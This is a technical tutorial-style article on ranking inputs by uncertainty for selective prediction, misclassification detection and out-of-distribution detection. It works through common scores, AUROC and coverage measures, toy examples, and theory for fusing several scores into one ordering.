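# Combining several uncertainty scores into one ordering for selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection

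## Uncertainty scores and the decisions that rest on ranking them

A classifier is a trained model that gives each input one label from a fixed list. It labels every input, even a blurred photograph or a picture of an object that is not on the list. A system that uses a classifier therefore needs a rule for when to use the label and when to withhold it and pass the input to a person. Such rules usually rest on an uncertainty score, a number computed for each input that is higher when the model's prediction deserves less trust. The system answers when the score is low and abstains when it is high. Researchers have proposed many such scores, but the scores often differ on which inputs are doubtful, which raises the question of how to combine several of them into one ordering of inputs from most to least trustworthy.

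### Three tasks and what counts as a failure

Selective prediction means answering only the inputs ranked most trustworthy. *SelectiveNet* (2019) gives the usual formal version, a pair (f, g) in which f makes the prediction and g equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Giving a wrong answer counts as a failure, while withholding a right one only lowers coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought the idea to deep networks with a procedure that lets the user set a tolerable risk and finds a threshold that keeps selective risk within that limit with high probability.

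Misclassification detection does not use a threshold. All inputs are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data, and the score should rank misclassified inputs above correctly classified ones.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to catch inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, whatever label the classifier gives them. These inputs are "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they are plainly different. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) posed this task alongside misclassification detection and tried one score on both. The two tasks conflict on misclassified in-distribution (ID) images, which a misclassification detector should flag and an OOD detector should not.

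A score can do badly at one task and still be useful for another. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, found detectors that separated ID from OOD inputs hardly better than chance on average. Abstaining on the inputs these detectors scored highest still typically cut the prediction error more than random abstention did. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package with a benchmark, found that a single network was highly competitive at selective prediction on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but that several methods, including an ensemble of networks, clearly beat it at far-OOD detection.

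A deployed system meets both kinds of trouble in one stream. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, therefore count both in the selective risk:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{answered ID errors} + \text{answered OOD inputs}}{\text{all answered inputs}}$$

Every answer to an OOD input is a failure under this definition, whatever label came out. (Their coverage, unlike the one above, counts ID inputs only.)

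### Five common scores

Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to class $k$ for input $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the input's features, the list of numbers that the network passes to its output layer.

The simplest score is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

It reads how far the top class falls short of certainty. Predictive entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

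$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

It reads how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes.

Ensemble disagreement needs several networks, typically trained from different random starts. With $M$ members, member predictions $p^{(m)}$ and mean prediction $\bar p$, it is the entropy of the mean minus the mean of the entropies:

$$D(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

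It reads how much of the spread in the average comes from members contradicting each other.

The last two scores ignore the output probabilities and look at where the input lands among the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one Gaussian cloud per class to the training features, with a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them. Their Mahalanobis score, with the sign flipped so that higher means more uncertain, is

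$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

It reads the squared distance to the nearest class mean, and counts a step as longer in directions where the training features vary little. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the Gaussian assumption. It rescales every feature vector to length one, $z = f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

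$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

It reads how isolated the input is from anything in the training set.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Many authors sort such scores by the kind of uncertainty they are meant to measure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the label itself. If half of all readers take a scrawled digit for a 4 and half for a 9, more training data will not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. The disagreement formula gives the standard split, in which the entropy of the mean counts as total uncertainty, the mean entropy as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part.

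An ensemble with two members and two classes illustrates the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the mean prediction and each member's prediction have entropy 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The members don't disagree, so all 0.69 counts as aleatoric. If one member predicts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the mean is still (0.5, 0.5), but each member's prediction has zero entropy, so all 0.69 counts as epistemic. Predictive entropy is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them alone.

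Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the class of models and the features chosen. A photograph too coarse to tell a cat from a dog is inherently ambiguous to a classifier that sees only those pixels, but a sharper camera would remove the ambiguity. They also relay a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that the disagreement term can be too small when members' predictions are diffuse but different. For example, members that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) prefer opposite classes, but the formula gives a disagreement of only 0.02.

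In *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) point out that aleatoric uncertainty can be undefined for OOD inputs. A picture of an animal, for example, has no true distribution over the ten digits, so an estimate of its aleatoric uncertainty as a digit can take any value. Adding this estimate to an epistemic term makes the total arbitrary too.

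Some researchers have concluded that the dichotomy should be dropped, while others keep it and blame the current mathematics. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) instead derives both terms from the choice of loss function, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Logarithmic loss yields the entropy split above and squared loss yields a split into variances, so two measures may disagree because they come from different losses. This explains why there are so many measures, but not which one to use. The label "epistemic" is not a reliable guide to usefulness either. Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty in active learning, where the model picks the examples that people should label next, even though epistemic uncertainty should be the right criterion there almost by definition. A score used to decide which predictions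 to withhold should be judged by whether it ranks the failures at the top.

### Measuring an ordering

The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives (errors or OOD inputs) correctly flagged against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative, with ties counting as one half. A random ordering scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering scores 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is less suitable when one class is far rarer than the other.

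The false-positive rate at 95% detection describes a single point on that curve. It is the share of negatives that the system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the positives. Its value depends on which class is treated as positive. Lee and colleagues, and more recently *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), treat ID inputs as the positives, so they report the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. This is a different point on the curve from the one obtained when OOD inputs are the positives. AUROC does not change when the classes swap roles and the score changes sign.

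The accuracy–coverage curve plots a selective predictor's accuracy on the inputs it answers against coverage, the fraction of inputs it answers. The predictor answers inputs in order of increasing uncertainty score. Many papers plot the error rate instead and report the area under that curve. This area averages over all coverages, including some that a user may never need. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a rule that does better between 50% and 70% coverage can have the better area and still do worse at 80%. Someone who must answer 80% of inputs should compare rules at that coverage.

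We can work through all of this by hand using six inputs with invented values. The classifier gets ID inputs A, B, D and E right and ID input C wrong. Input F is OOD.

| Input | Status | 1 − MSP | Its square | Accuracy if the system answers down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID, right | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 100% |
| B | ID, right | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 100% |
| C | ID, wrong | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 67% |
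| D | ID, right | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 75% |
| E | ID, right | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 80% |
| F | OOD | 0.60 | 0.3600 | 67% |

Misclassification detection excludes F. C is then the only positive, and it outranks A and B but not D and E, so AUROC is 2/4 = 0.5, no better than chance. For OOD detection, F is the positive and outranks all five ID inputs, so AUROC is 1.0. If C and F both count as failures, there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a failure and a correct answer. F outranks all four correct answers and C outranks two, so AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. Catching 95% of two failures requires catching both, so the threshold has to be 0.10. That also flags D and E, giving a false-positive rate of 2/4. The accuracy column drops at C, a confident mistake, and rises again before F.

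Using the squared column instead doesn't change how any pair compares, so the sorted list, each AUROC and the curve stay the same. This holds for any strictly increasing function $h$, because $s(x) > s(x')$ exactly when $h(s(x)) > h(s(x'))$. A threshold $\tau$ on the old score becomes $h(\tau)$ on the new one and accepts the same inputs. The Mahalanobis score can therefore be either the distance or its square.

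The function must be strictly increasing. Capping the score at 0.30 ties D, E and F, so F's comparisons with D and E each count for only half a point, and the AUROC for all failures drops from 0.75 to 0.625. The same function must also apply to all inputs. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) pools predictions from five models, each with its confidences rescaled differently, to study which cervical smear images to defer. It notes that the area under the curve for the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five models' separate areas.

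Because only order matters, a score can be useless as a probability and still rank inputs well. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its top class an average probability of 91%. Real digits mostly scored higher, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. Ten years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe MSP as the standard reference point for OOD detection.

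### From an ordering to a threshold

To decide where in an ordering to stop answering, practitioners use a calibration set, which is held-out ID data for fitting a threshold, a scale or a map from scores to ranks. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) fits a threshold on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. He fixes a grid of candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, he counts the accepted calibration images and the errors among them, then computes a statistical upper limit on the true error rate, raised to account for testing 315 rules at once. He chooses the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping this limit under the target.

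With a 5% error target and 1,000 labelled calibration images, the entropy threshold accepted 84.82% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The error rate was below the target largely because guaranteeing the target from limited data requires a cautious threshold. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on a simple feature-distance score could be guaranteed to meet the target. These figures come from a single training run, and the guarantee doesn't cover OOD inputs because it assumes that future inputs follow the calibration distribution. Calibration sets don't always need labels. For example, Kotelevskii and colleagues fit a map from scores to ranks using only the inputs.

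### Why several scores raise a new problem

Everything so far relied on the fact that one of two different numbers is always larger. Several scores for one input form a score vector, and vectors, as Kotelevskii and colleagues put it, "lack a canonical order". Suppose that C has a Mahalanobis score of 9 and D a score of 4. C is then more uncertain on the Mahalanobis score, but D is more uncertain on one minus MSP (0.30 against 0.10). Neither AUROC nor the accuracy–coverage curve can be computed for the pair of scores until someone decides how to rank the inputs.

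Li and colleagues postpone the choice of how to combine two scores by setting a separate threshold for each and answering only when an input passes both. But they compute their summary measures by searching the evaluation data for the best pairs of thresholds, and a system in use would still need a rule for setting both thresholds at each level of coverage.

Combining scores into a fused score, a single number computed from the vector of scores, imposes an order on the inputs, and small choices in the formula can change that order. For example, if we add 0.03 times the Mahalanobis score to one minus MSP, C gets 0.37 and D gets 0.42, so D ranks as more uncertain. If we square one minus MSP before adding, C gets 0.28 and D gets 0.21, so C ranks as more uncertain, even though squaring didn't change the order when that score was used alone.

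## Why one score misses some failures

Combining uncertainty scores is worthwhile only if no single score is enough. The usual argument that none is enough is that predictions fail for different reasons, while each score depends on one kind of evidence about the input. Some failures therefore leave a given score no higher than it would be for a correct prediction. Combining scores helps with these failures only if they raise another score, an assumption that often goes unstated.

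### Causes and evidence

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, list several causes of unreliable predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty would cause errors even in a classifier that had learned the true distribution perfectly. Real classifiers also rely on assumptions that may be false, are trained on too few or unrepresentative examples, and receive data from a different distribution after deployment.

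It is only roughly true that each score depends on one kind of evidence. One minus MSP uses the output probabilities and the Mahalanobis score uses the features, but a network computes its probabilities from the same features. Aleatoric and epistemic estimates overlap too. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of estimators on ImageNet and found that no approach produced a pair of estimators that each tracked only its own source of uncertainty. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where*, they also observed that the two kinds of estimate often rank inputs similarly, and de Jong and colleagues have since proved that valid estimators must be correlated in this way.

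Some single scores mix two kinds of evidence by design. Detavernier and De Bock measure how far one could distort a classifier's probability distribution before its prediction changed. For classifiers that model inputs and labels jointly, one version of this measure rises and falls with the gap between the joint probabilities of the predicted class $\hat c$ and the runner-up $c'$:

$$P(\hat c, x) - P(c', x) = P(x)\,\big[P(\hat c \mid x) - P(c' \mid x)\big]$$

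The gap is the input's density multiplied by the margin between the two classes, so it is small when the input is rare or when the classes are nearly tied. A low value can therefore indicate either an unfamiliar input or an ambiguous one. But this product already combines two scores, with the trade-off between them fixed in advance.

### The two-Gaussian experiment

Kotelevskii and colleagues built a small example in which two common scores fail in opposite ways. Each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud in the plane. The clouds have centres at (−0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) and share the covariance matrix

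$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

so they overlap heavily. The classifier is logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line and grows more confident with distance from that line. For the OOD data, they placed a third cloud where the classifier is overconfident. They then compared one minus MSP, the Mahalanobis score, and a fused score that combines the two by optimal transport. The AUROCs were:

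| Task | 1 − MSP | Mahalanobis | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | 0.766 | 0.445 | 0.710 |
| OOD detection | 0.099 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The geometry explains these numbers. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has plenty of data, it learns approximately

$$t(x) = 2.14\,x_1 - 0.90\,x_2 + 0.09, \qquad 1 - \text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{|t(x)|}}$$

The boundary is the line $t(x) = 0$, and one minus MSP depends only on how far the input is from it. The Mahalanobis score, with the two coordinates as features, depends only on how far the input is from the nearer class centre. Here are both scores at four points chosen for illustration:

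| Point | Position | 1 − MSP | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | Centre of one class | 0.16 | 0 |
| (0, 0.1) | Midway between the centres | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| (4, −2) | Far from the data, deep on one side | 0.00003 | 30.4 |
| (2.7, 6.5) | Far from the data, on the boundary | 0.50 | 35.3 |

ID points lie on both sides of the boundary, many close to it. An OOD cloud deep on one side, like the point (4, −2), is farther from the boundary than almost all of them, so one minus MSP ranks it as more trustworthy than the training data. The score's AUROC for OOD detection is therefore only 0.099. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.901 but lower the AUROC for misclassification to 0.234. The reversed score would also miss an OOD cloud around (2.7, 6.5), where one minus MSP is near its maximum.

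The Mahalanobis score has the opposite weakness. Most errors lie between the two centres, where an input is close to both. The two classes are equally likely at the midpoint, but its score is only 0.8, compared with an average squared distance of 2 from an ID point to its own class centre. Correct predictions on the outer edges of the clouds therefore often score higher than the errors, so the AUROC for misclassification is slightly below chance.

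The fused score does well on both tasks, but it is worse than one minus MSP on misclassification, where the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 23.4% to 29.0%. Some loss is hard to avoid because logistic regression is the correct model for two Gaussians with the same covariance. With enough data, one minus MSP therefore equals the true probability of error, and no other ordering can be better on average. Mixing in a distance then only disturbs a good ordering. The experiment shows that a score can fail this badly, but not how often that happens, because Kotelevskii and colleagues put the OOD cloud where they knew the classifier would be overconfident.

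### Identical logits, different features

Deep networks have another way to be confidently wrong, because they ignore part of their own features. The last layer multiplies the feature vector $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split the features into a part along the weight vector $w$ of the predicted class and a residual perpendicular to it:

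$$z = z_\parallel + z_\perp, \qquad z_\parallel = \frac{z^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The predicted class's logit depends only on $z_\parallel$.

A toy network has three features and two classes, and its logits are the first two features. Inputs with features (4, 1, 2) and (4, 1, −2) both have logits (4, 1). One minus MSP is therefore 0.047 for both, and any other score that uses only the logits also gives them equal values. Their residuals are (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −2). If training examples of the predicted class typically have residuals along (0, 1, 2), the cosine similarity with that direction is 1 for the first input and −0.6 for the second, so a score based on the residual can separate them.

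In any network with more features than classes, some different feature vectors must produce the same logits. ResNet-50, an image classifier, has 2,048 features for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, has only 768 features for the same classes, so its full list of logits may determine the features. But a single number computed from those logits, such as one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), cannot determine them.

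Real OOD inputs tend to have unusual residuals, though how unusual depends on the network. Yang and colleagues compared the average cosine similarity of ID inputs with that of OOD inputs in five combinations of network and training set. The gap was at most 0.09 in the three convolutional networks, but 0.27 and 0.33 in the two transformers. The residual also helps less when the OOD images closely resemble the training data.

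Scores from perpendicular parts of the features can still be correlated, because perpendicular parts of a vector can vary together from one input to the next. Yang and colleagues argue that such scores fail almost independently, but the correlation was 0.30 to 0.40 in the cases they plotted. A low correlation also does not show that two scores complement each other. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the correlation between the Mahalanobis score and a nearest-neighbour distance was −0.06 because the Mahalanobis score was noise, separating ID from OOD inputs no better than chance.

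### Why two epistemic scores disagree

Ensemble disagreement and the Mahalanobis score are both called "epistemic", yet they often identify different inputs as unfamiliar. As Kotelevskii and colleagues point out, ordinary training doesn't ensure that ensemble members make different predictions on OOD inputs, although a suitable training objective and a large enough ensemble can encourage them to.

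Ensemble members can agree far from the data. In the two-Gaussian plane, suppose two logistic regressions, fitted to different samples, give the point (4, −2) values of $t$ of 8 and 12. Both assign more than 99.9% probability to the same class, so their disagreement is about 0.0001. Near the boundary, values of −2 and 2 also differ by 4 but give a disagreement of 0.33. Members that extrapolate in the same direction agree more as an input moves away from the boundary, even if it also moves away from all the training data.

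How much members disagree also depends on choices that people make for other reasons. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) mentions the batch size, the learning rate, the initialization, and whether each member trains on its own resample of the data. Too much regularization, which holds a network to simpler functions, usually makes ensembles overestimate aleatoric and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. However, confident agreement far from the data can be justified, for example if the true logits are known to be a linear function of the input.

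In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to epistemic scores. With unlimited ID data, a model becomes certain of its parameters and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, but OOD inputs still exist. They tested this by fitting a linear layer with uncertain weights to fixed features of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a model with no uncertainty about its weights. A linear layer is a favourable case for their argument, because enough ID data can determine its weights. A deep network can fit the same data in many ways that give different predictions on other inputs, so more ID data need not make ensemble members agree on OOD inputs.

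Density scores don't need disagreement, but they fail when the network gives new inputs features similar to those of its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis score separated in-distribution images from dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

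Even when the features contain a useful difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs, irrelevant dimensions can obscure it. Li and colleagues kept only the most useful feature directions, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.10 on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But they needed OOD data to find those directions, and in one transformer, the directions that helped most with one OOD dataset hurt detection on others.

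Density scores can also break down when the network or the reference set changes. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour distance averaged an AUROC of 0.815 for a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but only 0.448 for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Most of the drop came from using only about 1% of the ImageNet training images as possible neighbours, since the AUROC rose to 0.778 with all of them. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to hubness, a high-dimensional problem where a few training points are the nearest neighbours of a great many inputs, which makes OOD inputs look deceptively close to the data.

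### Choosing a score for each task

One response to all this is to pick the right score for each task instead of combining scores. The best theoretical support comes from Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*. They prove that, for selective prediction, the best ordering ranks inputs by their expected loss. If a system answered an input with a higher expected loss than one it withheld, swapping the two would lower its average loss. When the loss is the error rate, the model's own estimate of expected loss is

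$$1 - \max_k \bar p_k(x)$$

which is one minus MSP for the ensemble's average prediction. No separate epistemic score is needed.

Hofman and colleagues compared three epistemic scores derived from different losses and concluded that none is best for every task. When they used an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 to detect CIFAR-100 images as out-of-distribution, the usual disagreement score reached an AUROC of 0.860, against 0.762 for the score based on the error rate. In active learning, the score based on the error rate did best. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise advise on which estimator to use for each task.

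The theorem is a strong argument for one minus MSP when all inputs are ID and the model's probabilities are good. It is a much weaker argument on OOD inputs, because the ranking it justifies uses the true expected loss, and a system has only the model's estimate. At (4, −2) in the two-Gaussian plane, the estimated chance of error is 0.00003, although the point may belong to neither class. There is no matching theorem for OOD detection, and the experiments don't settle which score to use. When Kotelevskii and colleagues tested the same pair of image datasets, an aleatoric score reached 0.917 and an epistemic one 0.905.

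Li and colleagues argue that neither confidence nor feature distance measures whether an input is OOD. A classifier can be unsure which of its labels fits an ID photograph, and it can also confidently label an object that belongs to none of its classes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the classifier's classes, and logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of other classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On photographs of striped textures, the same kind of score did about as well as chance.

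Their argument also counts against combining scores. They added normalized versions of MSP and the Mahalanobis score, and the sum beat both components for some networks on a dataset of textures. It had no clear advantage on iNaturalist, which contains plant and animal photographs, or on ImageNet-OOD, whose images are closer to the training data. So one score doesn't always catch the failures that the other misses. In the extreme case, such as the dogs that a network confuses with cats, both scores can miss the failure because overlapping features produce overlapping logits.

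Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features to estimate how well any score could perform. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest network they tried. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better. The result is still discouraging, because the classifier trained on OOD examples, which a real detector doesn't have.

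### When the kind of failure is unknown

The main objection to task-specific scores is that inputs to a deployed system aren't labelled as ambiguous, unfamiliar or neither, so the system can't be told which task it faces. Yang and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to choose a score without knowing which OOD inputs will turn up. Detavernier and De Bock add that, without labelled deployment data, even a classifier that had learned its training distribution perfectly could not measure how far the deployment distribution had shifted.

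Collecting examples of OOD inputs is of limited help, because a detector trained on them can miss other kinds of OOD input. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble the examples it had seen, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. People can collect suitable examples and use them to choose a score only when they expect a specific change, such as images from a new scanner.

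The reply is not persuasive when the task is known. If a separate check guarantees that every input is ID, one minus MSP is the better score in the two-Gaussian example. The fused score's AUROC is 0.056 lower, and its protection against OOD inputs is unnecessary. When the kind of failure is unknown, we still have to choose how to combine the scores, because any formula implies a judgement about how much each kind matters.

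The AUROCs from the two-Gaussian experiment give a sense of the trade-off. If OOD detection gets weight $w$ and misclassification detection gets weight $1 - w$, the weighted average for the fused score exceeds that for one minus MSP when

$$0.710\,(1-w) + 1.000\,w > 0.766\,(1-w) + 0.099\,w$$

which holds once $w$ is above about 0.06. Even a small concern about OOD inputs would justify fusion in this example. That threshold is so low because the OOD cloud sits where one minus MSP does worst. With the cloud far out along the boundary instead, one minus MSP would catch most of it unaided, and fusion would have much less to add.

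## The best rule when the costs and the unfamiliar data are known

How much a second score adds depends on where the OOD inputs lie and how serious each kind of failure is. Practitioners rarely know either, but if they knew both, statistical theory would give a best ordering. That ordering is a useful standard for the practical methods, because each replaces an unknown part of it with an assumption.

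### Ordering by a density ratio

Take OOD detection first. Let $s$ be an input's score vector, and let $p_{\text{in}}(s)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(s)$ be the densities of score vectors among ID and OOD inputs. Any detector that flags some score vectors will wrongly flag a share of the ID inputs. The relevant theorem is Neyman and Pearson's lemma of 1933, which Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply to selective prediction. For any given share of wrongly flagged ID inputs, the detector that catches the most OOD inputs flags the score vectors with the highest ratio

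$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(s)}{p_{\text{in}}(s)}$$

To see why, suppose a detector flags a region where the ratio is 2 and passes a region where it is 5. It could stop flagging a part of the first region that contains 1% of ID inputs, and instead flag a part of the second that contains another 1%. It would then lose 2% of the OOD inputs and gain 5%, with no more false alarms. The detector can be improved this way until every flagged score vector has at least as high a ratio as every unflagged one. Since the ratio ordering catches the most OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate, it also has the highest AUROC.

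The lemma covers only orderings computed from the scores. No such ordering can separate two images that have the same score vector.

The best ordering depends on the OOD data as well as the ID data. Here is an invented example in which each of two scores is either low or high, with two possible sets of OOD inputs, P and Q:

| First score | Second score | ID inputs | OOD set P | Ratio for P | OOD set Q | Ratio for Q |
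|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 82% | 10% | 0.12 | 10% | 0.12 |
| High | Low | 8% | 40% | 5 | 8% | 1 |
| Low | High | 8% | 8% | 1 | 40% | 5 |
| High | High | 2% | 42% | 21 | 42% | 21 |

Suppose the detector may flag 10% of ID inputs. Against P, it should flag the second and last rows, which catches 82% of the OOD inputs. The same rule catches only 50% of Q. Flagging the last row and a random half of the inputs in each middle row catches 66% of each set, so it is safer, though not the best rule against either.

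Any ordering fixed in advance is likewise the best possible for some OOD data and the worst possible for other OOD data. If the OOD density is the ID density multiplied by an increasing function of the fused score, the ratio of OOD to ID density rises with the score, so the ordering is the best possible. If the function is decreasing, the ordering is the worst possible. (Birnbaum proved a related result for combining significance tests in 1954.) Choosing a fused score therefore means guessing what the OOD data will look like. For example, a score that rises as ID density falls is optimal if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space. The Mahalanobis score approximates that ordering when the classes are well-separated Gaussian clouds.

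The lemma also applies to misclassification detection if wrong predictions replace OOD inputs and correct predictions replace ID inputs. If $e(x)$ is the probability that the prediction for $x$ is wrong, the ratio of the two densities is proportional to the odds of an error, $e(x)/(1-e(x))$. These odds rise with $e(x)$, so the lemma agrees with the earlier argument for one minus MSP on ID data. Heng and Soh extend the result to the gap between the two highest logits. When almost all the probability lies on two classes, that gap is the logarithm of the odds between them, so an error is more likely when the gap is smaller.

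They also build two scores that estimate the ratio from features. The first fits one Gaussian to the training examples the classifier gets right and another to those it gets wrong, then compares the input's Mahalanobis distances to the two. This comparison is optimal if both groups are Gaussian. The second uses nearest-neighbour distances and doesn't assume the groups are Gaussian, but its guarantee holds only as the number of examples in both groups goes to infinity. Both scores need enough wrong predictions on the training set, and a network that fits that set almost perfectly makes few.

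### When a second score helps a weighted sum

Estimating a ratio of densities is hard, so many methods use a weighted sum of scores instead. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) works out the best weights for two scores. Its detector uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from its training images. One score, $Z_R$, is the model's error in reconstructing an image from a noisy copy. The other, $Z_J$, measures how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the image.

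Rescale both scores so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 on ID data. Let $\rho$ be their correlation on ID data, and let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ be their means on OOD data. A weighted sum $S$ separates the two kinds of input by the standardized gap

$$d(S) = \frac{\text{mean of } S \text{ on OOD data} - \text{mean of } S \text{ on ID data}}{\text{standard deviation of } S \text{ on ID data}}$$

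The theorem states that the best weights are proportional to $C^{-1}\Delta$, where

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \Delta_R \\ \Delta_J \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight on $Z_R$ is therefore $\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J$ and the weight on $Z_J$ is $\Delta_J - \rho\,\Delta_R$, up to a common positive factor that doesn't affect the order. The largest possible squared gap is

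$$d_{\max}^2 = \Delta_J^2 + \frac{(\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The formula comes from splitting $Z_R$ into the part that $Z_J$ predicts on ID data, $\rho Z_J$, and a leftover, $Z_R - \rho Z_J$. On ID data, the leftover is uncorrelated with $Z_J$ and has variance $1-\rho^2$. Its mean on OOD data is $\Delta_R - \rho\Delta_J$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best weighted sum of two uncorrelated scores has a squared gap equal to the sum of their squared gaps. The formula's first term is the squared gap of $Z_J$ alone, so the second term is what $Z_R$ adds.

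Suppose $\Delta_J = 2$ and $\Delta_R = 1$, so that $Z_J$ is the better score. The benefit of adding $Z_R$ then depends on the correlation:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Best weight on $Z_R$ when $Z_J$ has weight 1 | Best gap | Gap with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 3.06 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 2.24 | 1.58 |

When the correlation is 0.5, $Z_R$ adds nothing to $Z_J$, although it detects OOD inputs when used alone. An ID input with $Z_J = 2$ has $Z_R = 1$ on average, the same as OOD inputs. Giving both scores equal weight only adds noise, so the sum does worse than $Z_J$ alone. If the scores have normal distributions with the same variance on ID and OOD data, the gap of 2.00 for $Z_J$ gives an AUROC of 0.921, and the gap of 1.73 for the sum gives 0.890.

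When the correlation is 0.8, an ID input with $Z_J = 2$ typically has $Z_R$ around 1.6. OOD inputs average only 1 on $Z_R$, so a low $Z_R$ alongside a high $Z_J$ is evidence that an input is OOD. The best weight on $Z_R$ is therefore negative, which means a higher $Z_R$ lowers the combined uncertainty score even though $Z_R$ itself measures uncertainty.

A negative weight is risky if later OOD data differ from the data used to choose the weights. If new OOD inputs raise $Z_R$ by 3 and leave $Z_J$ unchanged, the weights that were best for the first OOD data produce a gap of −2.24, so the detector ranks most of the new inputs as more trustworthy than ID inputs. Equal weights would produce a gap of 1.58. Javid and colleagues allow only weights between 0 and 1. With that restriction and a correlation of 0.8, the best choice is $Z_J$ alone, which lowers the gap on the first OOD data from 2.24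 to 2.

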